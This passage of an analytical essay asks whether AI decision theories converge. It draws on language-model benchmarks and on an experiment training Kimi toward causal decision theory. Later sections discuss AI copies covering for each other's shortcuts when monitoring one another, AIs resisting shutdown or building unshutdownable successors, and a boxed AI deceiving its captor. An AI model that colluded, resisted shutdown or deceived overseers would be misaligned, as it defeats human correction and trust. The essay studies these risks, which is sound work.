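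Principles could shape some preferences that information can't. People who use reflective equilibrium in ethics, for example, need to decide how much simplicity should count. One suggestion is to import the standards of reasoning that succeed in physics and mathematics. The critic's argument needs this step, because agents seem most likely to agree on those epistemic principles. But Carlsmith asks why the standards should carry over. If simplicity helps in physics because the truth there is often simple, that gives us no reason to favour simple values unless there is a truth about values for them to match.

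A person could instead use whichever method of reflection she already endorses. But she may be torn between several, or she may endorse one until she learns that it would make her give up something she loves, at which point she could reasonably reject it. So her values help her choose the principles that shape them. Appealing to the method she would endorse after ideal reflection doesn't help, because we would first have to say what ideal reflection is. Many methods would also lead the people who use them to endorse them, just as someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

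Carlsmith allows that different kinds of reflection might produce the same result. Even if they don't, most of his possible idealised selves might agree on a good deal, and he doubts that many would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they could. Since the critic claimed only some convergence, this could be enough to support the claim for one person. It is much weaker evidence about different minds, because all of Carlsmith's idealised selves started out as Carlsmith. An AI with a different starting point could use the same method and reach a different result.

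### What choices cannot reveal

Principles can shape preferences only if agents have values separate from their preferences, which many decision theorists have denied. On what Easwaran calls the orthodox view, preferences come first, and probabilities and utilities are only a mathematical way of describing them. Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. If a person's values are just this utility function, two people with different preferences must differ in their beliefs or values, and not only in their principles.

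The uniqueness depends on an assumption about what people care about. Suppose two farmers are betting on whether there will be a drought. One thinks the chance is 1/2, but a dollar matters twice as much to her in a drought. The other thinks the chance is 2/3, and a dollar matters equally to him either way. For a bet that pays x dollars in a drought and y dollars otherwise, their expected utilities are

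First farmer: ½ × 2x + ½ × y = x + y/2

Second farmer: ⅔ × x + ⅓ × y = ⅔ × (x + y/2)

The second total is always two thirds of the first, so the farmers rank every such bet the same way. In Savage's theory, a dollar has the same utility whatever the weather, so both farmers would count as giving drought a probability of 2/3. That would be wrong about the first farmer, whose extra concern for droughts works like the degrees of caring that Dai thought might explain priors.

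The two would keep making the same bets however many forecasts they both heard. Suppose they hear one that is three times as likely if a drought is coming as if one isn't. The first now gives drought a probability of 3/4, and the second 6/7. But the first also values a dollar twice as much in a drought, so both still treat a dollar in a drought as worth six times a dollar otherwise.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that a representation of someone's preferences needn't describe what is going on in their mind. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes takes on all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old beliefs and utilities, although he would no longer be maximising expected utility given his new beliefs and desires.

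If they are right, it makes sense to say that two agents share values but differ in their principles, though we may need more than their choices to tell whether they do. Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs are connected to many things besides choice, including fear, anger, perception and memory. If the drought comes, the first farmer should be more surprised than the second, even though they placed the same bets.

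## Evidence from language models

The two farmers are hard to tell apart because we see only their bets. Language models are easier to study because researchers can ask a model for its probabilities as well as its choices, read the reasoning it writes before answering, and repeat the same question a thousand times. Several companies keep building more capable models, so researchers can also check whether more capable models agree more about decision theory and about values.

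A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, in pretraining, and then learns to behave as a useful assistant, in post-training. Either stage could give different models the same opinions, even if none of them reached those opinions by reasoning.

### Understanding a theory and agreeing with it

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about cases like Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. The capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a particular case, have answers that all sides accept, so a convinced two-boxer could get full marks on them. The attitude questions test what the model itself favours when the theories disagree.

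Oesterheld and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to agree more with EDT. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, one-boxing also correlated with higher scores on general tests of ability.

A weak model might lean towards EDT as strongly as a strong one but show it less, because it misunderstands some of the questions. The analysis published with the dataset controlled for how well a model understood each case, and the model's overall competence in decision theory still predicted its attitude to that case.

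The result has held up in models far more capable than those of 2024. The dataset is now called DTBench and, according to the research group Epoch AI, contains 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Anthropic found the same relationship when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports it again.

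Anthropic also varied how much reasoning each model did before answering. With more reasoning, models understood decision theory better and agreed more with EDT. This is some evidence that reasoning contributes to the trend, since a model's training is the same whether it thinks briefly or at length. But thinking longer also gives a model more opportunity to recall what people have written about the problem.

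### EDT or LDT?

The trend may not be towards EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's April results, points out that Opus 4.7 says no when asked whether it endorses EDT. The dataset's creators replied that EDT and functional decision theory (FDT), the best-known form of LDT, give the same answer to nearly all the questions. A model converging on either would produce much the same graph.

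Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT gave the same answer as EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT, not EDT, and it chose that answer in 10.

One of these was a blackmail problem. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal that will cost the agent $150 million and the agent won't pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is good evidence that there is no scandal. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there is one. Mythos 5 also refused, but it identified the paper the problem came from, recalled that the paper favours refusing, and noted that "the expected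 answer" was no. It is therefore hard to know how much of its answer came from the argument rather than from memory of the paper.

FDT doesn't account for all the exceptions. Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's creators, went through 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of them, which would mean the model departed from both. Cooper had already set aside 16 questions that also test something besides decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. A model could answer no without favoring CDT.

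### Seven models and a smaller prize

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test of seven leading models in early 2026. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave heads a probability of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Philosophers are much more divided on how many boxes to take.

The post lists several possible reasons. One-boxing might be more common in the training text, post-training raters might prefer it, or it might be correct. Copying text that contains both sides of an argument doesn't obviously produce unanimity, but the models could be giving more weight to some writers than to others.

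The test then replaced the million dollars with $1,001. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the values under EDT are

One box: 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01

DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to two boxes, and Kimi also switched. Grok got about the same numbers but still took one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, all three theories recommend taking both boxes, because LDT gives the same values as EDT here and CDT always favours two boxes. EDT and LDT would recommend one box only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek therefore seems to have been more principled than Grok, although the post suggests the opposite. Grok seems to have kept the popular answer to Newcomb's problem even though the reason for it no longer applied. If other models do this too, their agreement about the standard case is weak evidence that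 they share a decision theory.

### Training a model to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that deliberately changed a model's decision theory. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, in which a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the copy two.

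For each game, the researchers sampled 16 answers from the model and scored each by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

| Cooperators among the 16 | Score of each cooperator | Score of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
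| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Defectors outscore cooperators in every mixed group, so training makes defection more common, even though the average score falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads. The scoring compares answers while holding fixed what the others do, as a causal decision theorist would.

The training also affected Kimi's opinions outside the games. Afterwards, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Before training, Kimi agreed in 0 of 20 attempts that it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20.

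The training gave Kimi no new facts about Newcomb's problem, so a model's decision theory can change for reasons that have nothing to do with which theory is right. Other models might also lean towards EDT or LDT as a side effect of how their developers trained them. This doesn't by itself make decision theory like a value, since training can also make a model assert falsehoods about geography. The researchers also chose a very simple setting in which the effect would be easy to see. They think developers are unlikely to train commercial models on games like these, and they don't know how large the effect would be in more realistic training.

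### What models do when they meet a similar player

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does when points are at stake. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They ran each case ten times.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven out of ten games, then less often as similarity rose further, until it stopped cooperating altogether. GPT-4o mixed the two choices throughout.

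The models' written reasoning suggests that they weren't cooperating out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Getting the best result for oneself was an important justification for all the models, while the good of both players hardly appeared. As similarity rose, the argument that players who think alike will choose alike appeared more often. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a CDT agent would.

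Models that cooperate at different levels of similarity can have the same decision theory. Suppose two EDT agents play the game that the researchers used to train Kimi, and both take a similarity of s to mean that the other player makes the same choice with probability s. The first agent assumes that the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating is worth s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so it cooperates when s is above 0.5. The second agent assumes that the other player otherwise does the opposite. Cooperating is still worth 2s − 1, but defecting is worth 2(1 − s), so it cooperates only when s is above 0.75. Kundu and colleagues found examples of both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was more common.

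Other results are harder to explain as good reasoning under any theory. EDT gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if the similarity score is evidence about what the other player will do. But the test used to produce the score made little difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available.

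*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a related split across companies and generations of models. We would expect roughly this result if models shared their understanding of games but not their decision theories. We would also expect it if they differed in how much they care about other players or how far they trust them.

It would be useful to know whether a model's attitudes predict its conduct. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, it named FDT in all 100 attempts. GPT-5.4 mini defected against players it had been told were exactly like it, but it is a different, smaller model and might not have endorsed FDT. The Kimi experiment is better evidence of a connection, because the researchers rewarded only Kimi's conduct and its stated opinions moved in the same direction.

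### Do more capable models want the same things?

The best-known evidence about values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and counted how often a model chose each outcome.

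They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the standardised difference into a probability. If x is one unit better than y on average and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more the model resembles an agent with a single utility function.

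The fit improved and circular preferences, like the traveller's, became less common as models became larger. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular for less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

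Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became substantially more alike as capability rose, even between models from different families. They compared every pair of models using cosine similarity, which works much like a correlation. They suspect that pretraining on overlapping text causes this convergence.

If so, the claimant in the LessWrong exchange can't use language models to show that values don't converge. But the models give the critic little support either, because agreement that comes from training on the same text isn't agreement reached through reflection. The models also have some values that few people would defend. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this when asked directly.

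Another result bears on whether self-improvement would correct a value. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed, and asked the model how much it liked them. Larger models were less willing to accept reversals of their strong preferences, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder. They stress that this doesn't show that models resist changes in practice.

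### Problems with the measurements

Some of the apparent convergence in values could come from better measurement. Suppose the true values of any two models correlate at 0.8, whatever their size. If half the variation in small models' measured utilities is noise, two small models will seem to correlate at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If noise makes up a tenth of the variation for large models, the figure for two of them will be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The large models' values would seem more alike only because their answers were more consistent.

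Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's confident answers as a sign that its preferences are complete, but a forced choice can also produce confident answers when preferences are incomplete. The owner of the Fabergé egg could say "album" every time if nobody let her say that she had no preference. A better test would be whether adding a dollar to either item ever changes her answer.

Later work gives more mixed evidence of coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites tests by Tak and colleagues in which language models widely violated the axioms of expected utility, though models that reasoned for longer did much better. It also cites work by Chadwick and colleagues in which models' inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences left them open to bets that were certain to lose them money. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026)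 checks whether a model's answers to philosophical and other conceptual questions are consistent with each other, such as whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. In August 2026 even the best models were well short of full consistency.

Slama, Souly and colleagues note in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that worries about misaligned AI assume that models' stated preferences affect what they do, and that nobody had tested this rigorously. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer values from decisions instead. They ask a model for its probabilities and its choice, then work out how bad it must consider different mistakes. This method would distinguish the two farmers, who give drought different probabilities. But it assumes that the model chooses the best option given its probabilities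 and values. If two models differed only in how they weigh risks, the method would wrongly attribute different values to them.

### A fairer test

More capable models seem to agree more about both decision theory and values, so we can't infer from these results whether decision theory is more like values or empirical beliefs. Researchers could test this by training pairs of models that differ only in part of their training text. In one pair, the first model would read mostly arguments for one-boxing and the second mostly arguments for two-boxing. Another pair would read text expressing opposed values, such as different attitudes to animals. A third would read conflicting claims about something the models could work out for themselves, such as a result in mathematics.

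The researchers would then repeat this with more capable models and see which disagreements shrank. Suppose the two weak models in each pair differed by 40 percentage points on questions about that pair's subject, and among strong models the gap was 5 points for mathematics and 35 for values. A gap of about 10 points for decision theory would support the critic, and a gap of about 33 would support the claimant. If the gap for values also fell to 5, that would cast doubt on the claimant's premise that intelligent agents can keep different values, at least for language models.

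Such a test would have to give all the models the same post-training and correct for noise, so that consistency didn't look like agreement. It would need new problems, because a model that recognises a problem can repeat the published answer. It should also include games that a model plays with real copies of itself, since what a model does may differ from what it endorses. Some problems should separate EDT from LDT, which DTBench seldom does. DTBench's capability questions would help little in ranking the best models, since Fable 5 already gets 98% of them right.

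Nobody appears to have published a test like this. Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning while keeping each model's training fixed. The Kimi experiment varied training, but in only one model, and it included no matching attempt to change that model's values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly but did not try to change its decision theory.

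## What follows for predicting and designing AI systems

Until someone runs that test, developers won't know whether an AI's decision theory will behave like a belief or like a value, but they still have to decide how far to trust the AI to correct its own reasoning. Eli Tyre raised the same problem when he began the LessWrong exchange by asking why the early Singularity Institute thought people had to get decision theory right first if a self-improving AI could repair its own.

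### Why not leave it to the AI?

Yudkowsky's reason was that self-improving agents can settle on different decision theories. A CDT agent would modify itself to follow "son of CDT" and then see no reason to change further. But this doesn't rule out Dai's alternative, in which the AI looks for the best theory by argument.

Dai wants any AI that might become superintelligent to be able to find and fix flaws in decision theories, because researchers who look for these flaws can never rule out having missed one. *On the purposes of decision theory research* points out that nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, and that any definition might itself be flawed. Dai compares building an AI with this ability to factoring a large number, where it is easier to look for a good algorithm than to look for the factors directly.

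A reader asked how we could trust an AI to remove flaws we can't detect. Dai guessed that ways of doing philosophy are more forgiving of error than decision theories are. Someone with a slightly mistaken way of doing philosophy may use it to discover the mistake, whereas a CDT agent uses CDT to design its successor, "son of CDT". His evidence is that people plausibly start with a way of doing philosophy that would correct itself into the right one, but don't seem to start with a decision theory that would do so.

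An AI might not share that advantage. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* considers whether the universal prior and Bayesian updating are wrong, and suggests that if they are, this is an objective truth and not a peculiarity of human minds. But an agent that only updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility might be unable to recognise this.

Yudkowsky was sceptical of such plans in 2012 because he thought the hard part of a philosophical problem is knowing which procedure would give the right answer, rather than doing a long calculation. If we knew the procedure, we could probably work out the answer ourselves. He asked readers to imagine someone who claimed to have a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of computer time.

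Dai has described two designs for an AI that does philosophy. In one, programmers work out what doing philosophy consists of and write it as an algorithm. The objection is stronger against this design. In the other, the AI draws on the minds of human philosophers, and nobody has to understand how they do philosophy, but those philosophers have been arguing about Newcomb's problem for more than 50 years.

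Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered Tyre's question differently. The strange advice that CDT and EDT give in some cases suggested to him that researchers misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, and he thought clearing up the confusion should help them understand any system that pursues goals. He said the main reason to study decision theory was never the fear that someone would build CDT into an AI by mistake, and that MIRI would be happy for an AI to arrive at correct reasoning by accident. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thinks researchers need a theory of agents that covers values and decisions together, since we can't say what a value is without looking at what it does inside a mind. If she is right, asking whether decision theory belongs with values or with beliefs assumes a cleaner division than minds have.

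Bensinger's answer would hold even if Tyre were right about what a self-improving AI would do. Yudkowsky's fixed points support the claimant's doubt that intelligent agents would converge. Dai's plan works only if good reasoning leads towards the right theory from many starting points, which is closer to the critic's view. But Dai now thinks the field took harmful ideas from Yudkowsky, including the belief that decision theory is the most important open philosophical problem in AI safety.

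### Will copies of an AI work together?

Suppose a company uses two copies of an AI to check each other's code. Both have taken a shortcut, and each must decide whether to report the other. Reporting raises the reporter's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 3.

| | Copy cares only about its own score | Copy cares about the two scores added together |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Reports, which is 1 better whatever the other does | Keeps quiet, since reporting lowers the total by 2 |
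| EDT or LDT, certain that both choose alike | Keeps quiet, since 0 is better than 1 − 3 = −2 | Keeps quiet, since 0 is better than −4 |

The choice of decision theory matters only if copies of an AI system have separate aims. If they want the same thing, they will cover for each other under any of the theories, so a forecaster first has to know something about their values.

The critic in the LessWrong exchange thought that people who take CDT for granted, as economists do, keep making bad predictions about what many copies of an AI would do. The critic compared forecasting without a settled decision theory to reasoning about chance before probability theory existed. A participant replied that this was a good argument for knowing the basics of decision theory, but not for developing new theories. To predict what AI systems will do, we need to know which theory they actually use and what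 it recommends.

The critic found "basic" an odd word for points that nobody has stated formally and that very intelligent people still disagree about. Theorists study extreme cases because these are often easier, as in mathematics, and the critic didn't think anyone understood the ordinary cases better.

Copies that aren't quite identical are an ordinary case of this sort. Two copies may have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different instructions. Suppose they care only about their own scores, and let s be the probability that they choose alike. For an EDT agent, keeping quiet is worth −3(1 − s) and reporting is worth 1 − 3s, so it keeps quiet if s is above 2/3. A forecaster who can estimate s can predict what it will do. An LDT agent needs to know how the other copy's choice depends on the output of the agent's own decision procedure. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky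 and Soares don't explain how to calculate this. So even someone certain that an AI follows functional decision theory couldn't always work out whether it would report a copy with different instructions.

The forecaster could skip the derivation and run the two copies a thousand times, much as researchers have done with language models in prisoner's dilemmas. The results would be good evidence about those copies, but weaker evidence about a successor that has thought much longer about decision theory, or about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The participant who wanted only descriptive facts is probably right about systems researchers can already test, and the critic's worry applies more to systems that don't exist yet. Even the critic thought the theory wasn't worth much more time now, because a quick breakthrough seemed unlikely, but would probably have invested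 in it in MIRI's position 15 years earlier.

If the critic is right about convergence, developers should expect capable copies to cover for each other however the company trained them. On the claimant's view, whether copies do this depends on their training, and a company might deliberately train its monitors to reason as CDT recommends. The experiment on Kimi suggests that training can push a model toward CDT. But the claimant granted that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself before being copied would make itself cooperate with its copies, so a CDT monitor is reliable only if it can't commit itself in advance.

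The two views differ more over AI systems built by separate companies. Bensinger and Garfinkel discussed a similar case, in which a voter adopts son of CDT when she turns 20. Bensinger thought she would coordinate with friends whose thinking converged with hers over the following summer, but not with people who resembled her because they grew up together. Garfinkel doubted that she would coordinate even with the friends, since changing herself wouldn't change how they voted.

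By CDT's own standard, Garfinkel seems right unless the friends imitate her or can predict her. The same reasoning applies to two AI systems that resemble each other because they learned from much the same text. If one system rewrote itself, that would not cause the other to cooperate, so neither son of CDT would take the resemblance into account. EDT agents would take it into account, and so would LDT agents if they regarded the other system as running the same procedure.

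### Specifying a decision theory, or declining to

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them to prevent this. The claimant suggested that developers might also make an AI "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would avoid acts that rely on decision theories people might reject on reflection, and would help people work out what they think about decision theory. For example, it wouldn't give away half a company's resources in the hope that a distant twin would do something similar. The claimant had no opinion on whether this would work better or worse than making an AI corrigible about values.

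There is one reason to expect it to work worse. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice would like a certain hotel, in which case booking it is worth 30 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, in which case booking it is worth −20. If it books without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10

If it asks first and she refuses the hotel whenever she would hate it, the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth more because Alice knows what she likes. She may have no idea which decision theory she would accept after a year of reflection, so asking her about that is worth less.

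Sometimes there is also no act that every theory would approve. In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take the right. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent finds a note from her saying she predicted it would take the right box, so there is a bomb in the left.

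CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and being blown up, because an agent with that policy almost never faces a bomb and almost always saves $100. Abram Demski defends this advice, comparing someone who complains about it to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and then calls the bet irrational.

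A decision-theoretically corrigible AI would presumably refuse to blow itself up on the basis of a disputed theory. The predictor would foresee this, so the AI would pay $100 every time. An engineer who programs the AI before the predictor examines it would do better to make it take the left box, whichever theory she accepts. If the AI is worth a trillion dollars, the bomb's expected cost is only a trillionth of a dollar.

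Garfinkel uses the example to show a conflict between the principle that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse and the principle that a correct theory shouldn't recommend that people stop following it. No theory can satisfy both in every case, and Garfinkel would give up the second. Bensinger prefers functional decision theory partly because it endorses itself. The engineer can't determine from her calculation which of them is right about rationality, but she still has to decide whether her AI should carry out a good policy in the rare case where it can see that doing so will destroy it.

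Yudkowsky suggested in 2018 that developers could avoid much of this by building a limited AI first. He thought a CDT agent might be safe enough if it had one bounded task and considered only things near to it in space, time and probability. It would also have to be less capable than a general superintelligence and unable to rewrite itself freely. Such an agent would have no reason to think about distant twins. He didn't think CDT was suitable for anything as ambitious as Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

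He still wanted the builders to understand logical decision theory, so that they would know which thoughts the agent had to avoid. He compared this to choosing between two methods of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who chose the simpler method because it was easier to debug, but only if she also understood the more sophisticated one. This is sensible advice for a system with narrow limits, but it is less useful to a company whose AI is meant to work on almost anything.

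### Would reflection undo an aversion to meddling with shutdown?

As it reflects, an AI might keep its goals but lose a principle that made it safe. A proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives developers a reason to worry about this.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains why an AI with almost any goal might resist shutdown or correction. Most goals are easier for an AI to achieve if nobody switches it off or changes what it is aiming for. Developers could try to give the AI exactly the values people want, or a reliable aversion to resisting. Thornley fears that both may fail, partly because what people count as resistance is complicated. As a further safeguard, he proposes training the AI to have incomplete preferences of a particular kind.

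The AI would have preferences between possible lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley uses "lack of preference" to mean that the AI would choose at random between two such lives, and would keep doing so even if one of them became somewhat better. Exact indifference would not be enough, because a slight improvement to the longer life would then give the AI a reason to resist shutdown, and a slight improvement to the shorter one would give it a reason to seek shutdown.

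In one of his examples, people have failed to give an AI good values, and it wants only paperclips. It can let them shut it down or spend some of its resources resisting.

| | If it allows shutdown | If it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down early | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Shut down late | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |
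| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both rows, so it doesn't resist.

Thornley derives this behaviour from the lack of preference and a further assumption, which he illustrates with ice cream. If a wheel will decide which flavour you get, and you would pick at random between any two, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between short and long lives won't give anything up to make a long one more likely. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to behave like this by lowering their reward for choosing the same length repeatedly, while preventing them from seeing which lengths they chose before.

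The agent might conclude from a money pump like the one with the egg and the album that rational preferences must be complete. It would then have to form a view about how long it wanted to run. Thornley answers that the agent can protect itself from money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think this is irrational, but he replies that developers only need to know whether they can train an agent to do it, and he sees no reason why they couldn't.

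The plan also gives the agent little reason to rewrite itself. The agent already avoids the pump, so completing its preferences would use up resources without making any life of a given length better. Because that would leave it worse off by its present standards, the agent is stable in much the same sense as Gandhi when he refuses the murder pill.

But Gustafsson's arguments might still convince Thornley's agent that rejected options shouldn't influence its later choices. It would then abandon the plan and become vulnerable to the money pump again, and completing its preferences would look like a remedy. If the critic is right and reflection leads agents to complete their preferences, reflection would make Thornley's agent less safe. The agent is more likely to stay safe if the claimant is right and agents can keep the principles their training gave them. The proposal is also hard to reconcile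 with Dai's, because Dai wants an AI to revise its principles whenever it finds a good argument, whereas Thornley needs one that will keep a particular principle even if philosophers persuade it that the principle is irrational.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, makes a different objection, that such an agent's preferences are not incomplete at all. If we describe each outcome so that it includes the options the agent gave up, its choices fit a complete ranking, and it is in effect maximising expected utility over whole histories. Thornley agrees that we can always redescribe an agent like this but denies that it matters, since the new description gives the agent no reason to give anything up to influence when people shut it down.

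Harms also worries that the agent might build a second AI that nobody could shut down. In his example, creating an AI with Thornley's preferences takes 99,000 keystrokes and creating an ordinary paperclip maximiser takes only 55,000, so the agent might choose the ordinary one to save effort. Thornley expects an agent to find it easier to copy itself, and the copies would share its preferences. He adds that the agent wouldn't find it worthwhile to hide what it was doing, so people could watch for this. Harms replies that an agent can do terrible damage without resisting anyone, for instance by burning the biosphere for fuel.

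Thornley accepts that his argument has exceptions. An agent that resisted shutdown and survived might take this as evidence of its own power and expect to make more paperclips from then on. Resisting could then look better in the row for late shutdown, and the comparison would no longer favour allowing shutdown. He thinks such an agent would put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort is even stronger evidence of power. Such a weak effort is unlikely to succeed, but this is a weaker assurance than he gives for the ordinary case.

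### A shared decision theory wouldn't make an AI kind

Even if every capable AI converged on logical decision theory (LDT), their goals could stay the same. Some people hope that an AI that wanted only paperclips would still leave humanity a few galaxies, because LDT agents cooperate with each other. Nate Soares disagrees, arguing that they cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. For example, an LDT agent takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the million dollars is there whatever it does, and it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

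He considers someone who has locked up a paperclip maximiser and offers to release it in return for half the universe. Soares expects that it would simply manipulate or outwit its captor, but for the sake of argument he supposes that it can't. Once free, it does better by keeping everything, unless the captor would have foreseen this and kept it locked up. Let h be the chance that she releases an AI that would keep the bargain, and t the chance that she releases one that would break it. Keeping the bargain gets the AI half the universe with probability h, and breaking it gets the whole universe with probability t. It should be honest only if

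h × ½ > t

so she must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. A captor who can't tell them apart has h equal to t. She might think that a 50% chance of honesty gives her a quarter of the universe on average, but an AI that knows she is guessing has no reason to be honest.

The AI has an incentive to make its mind easy for her to read, but a stronger incentive to make it only seem easy to read. She would also have to check that the AI understood what she wanted done with her half. An AI that had learned from people's judgements might fill her half with things people would call good at first sight, including some that only looked good.

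This fits the earlier cases in which agents with different goals compromised at a distance because each agent's choice was evidence about what the others would do for it. Humans can't give an AI this reason to compromise if they can't make their own choices depend on what it will do. Soares thinks that if they understood the AI's reasoning well enough to do so, they could probably build one that wanted to help them in the first place.
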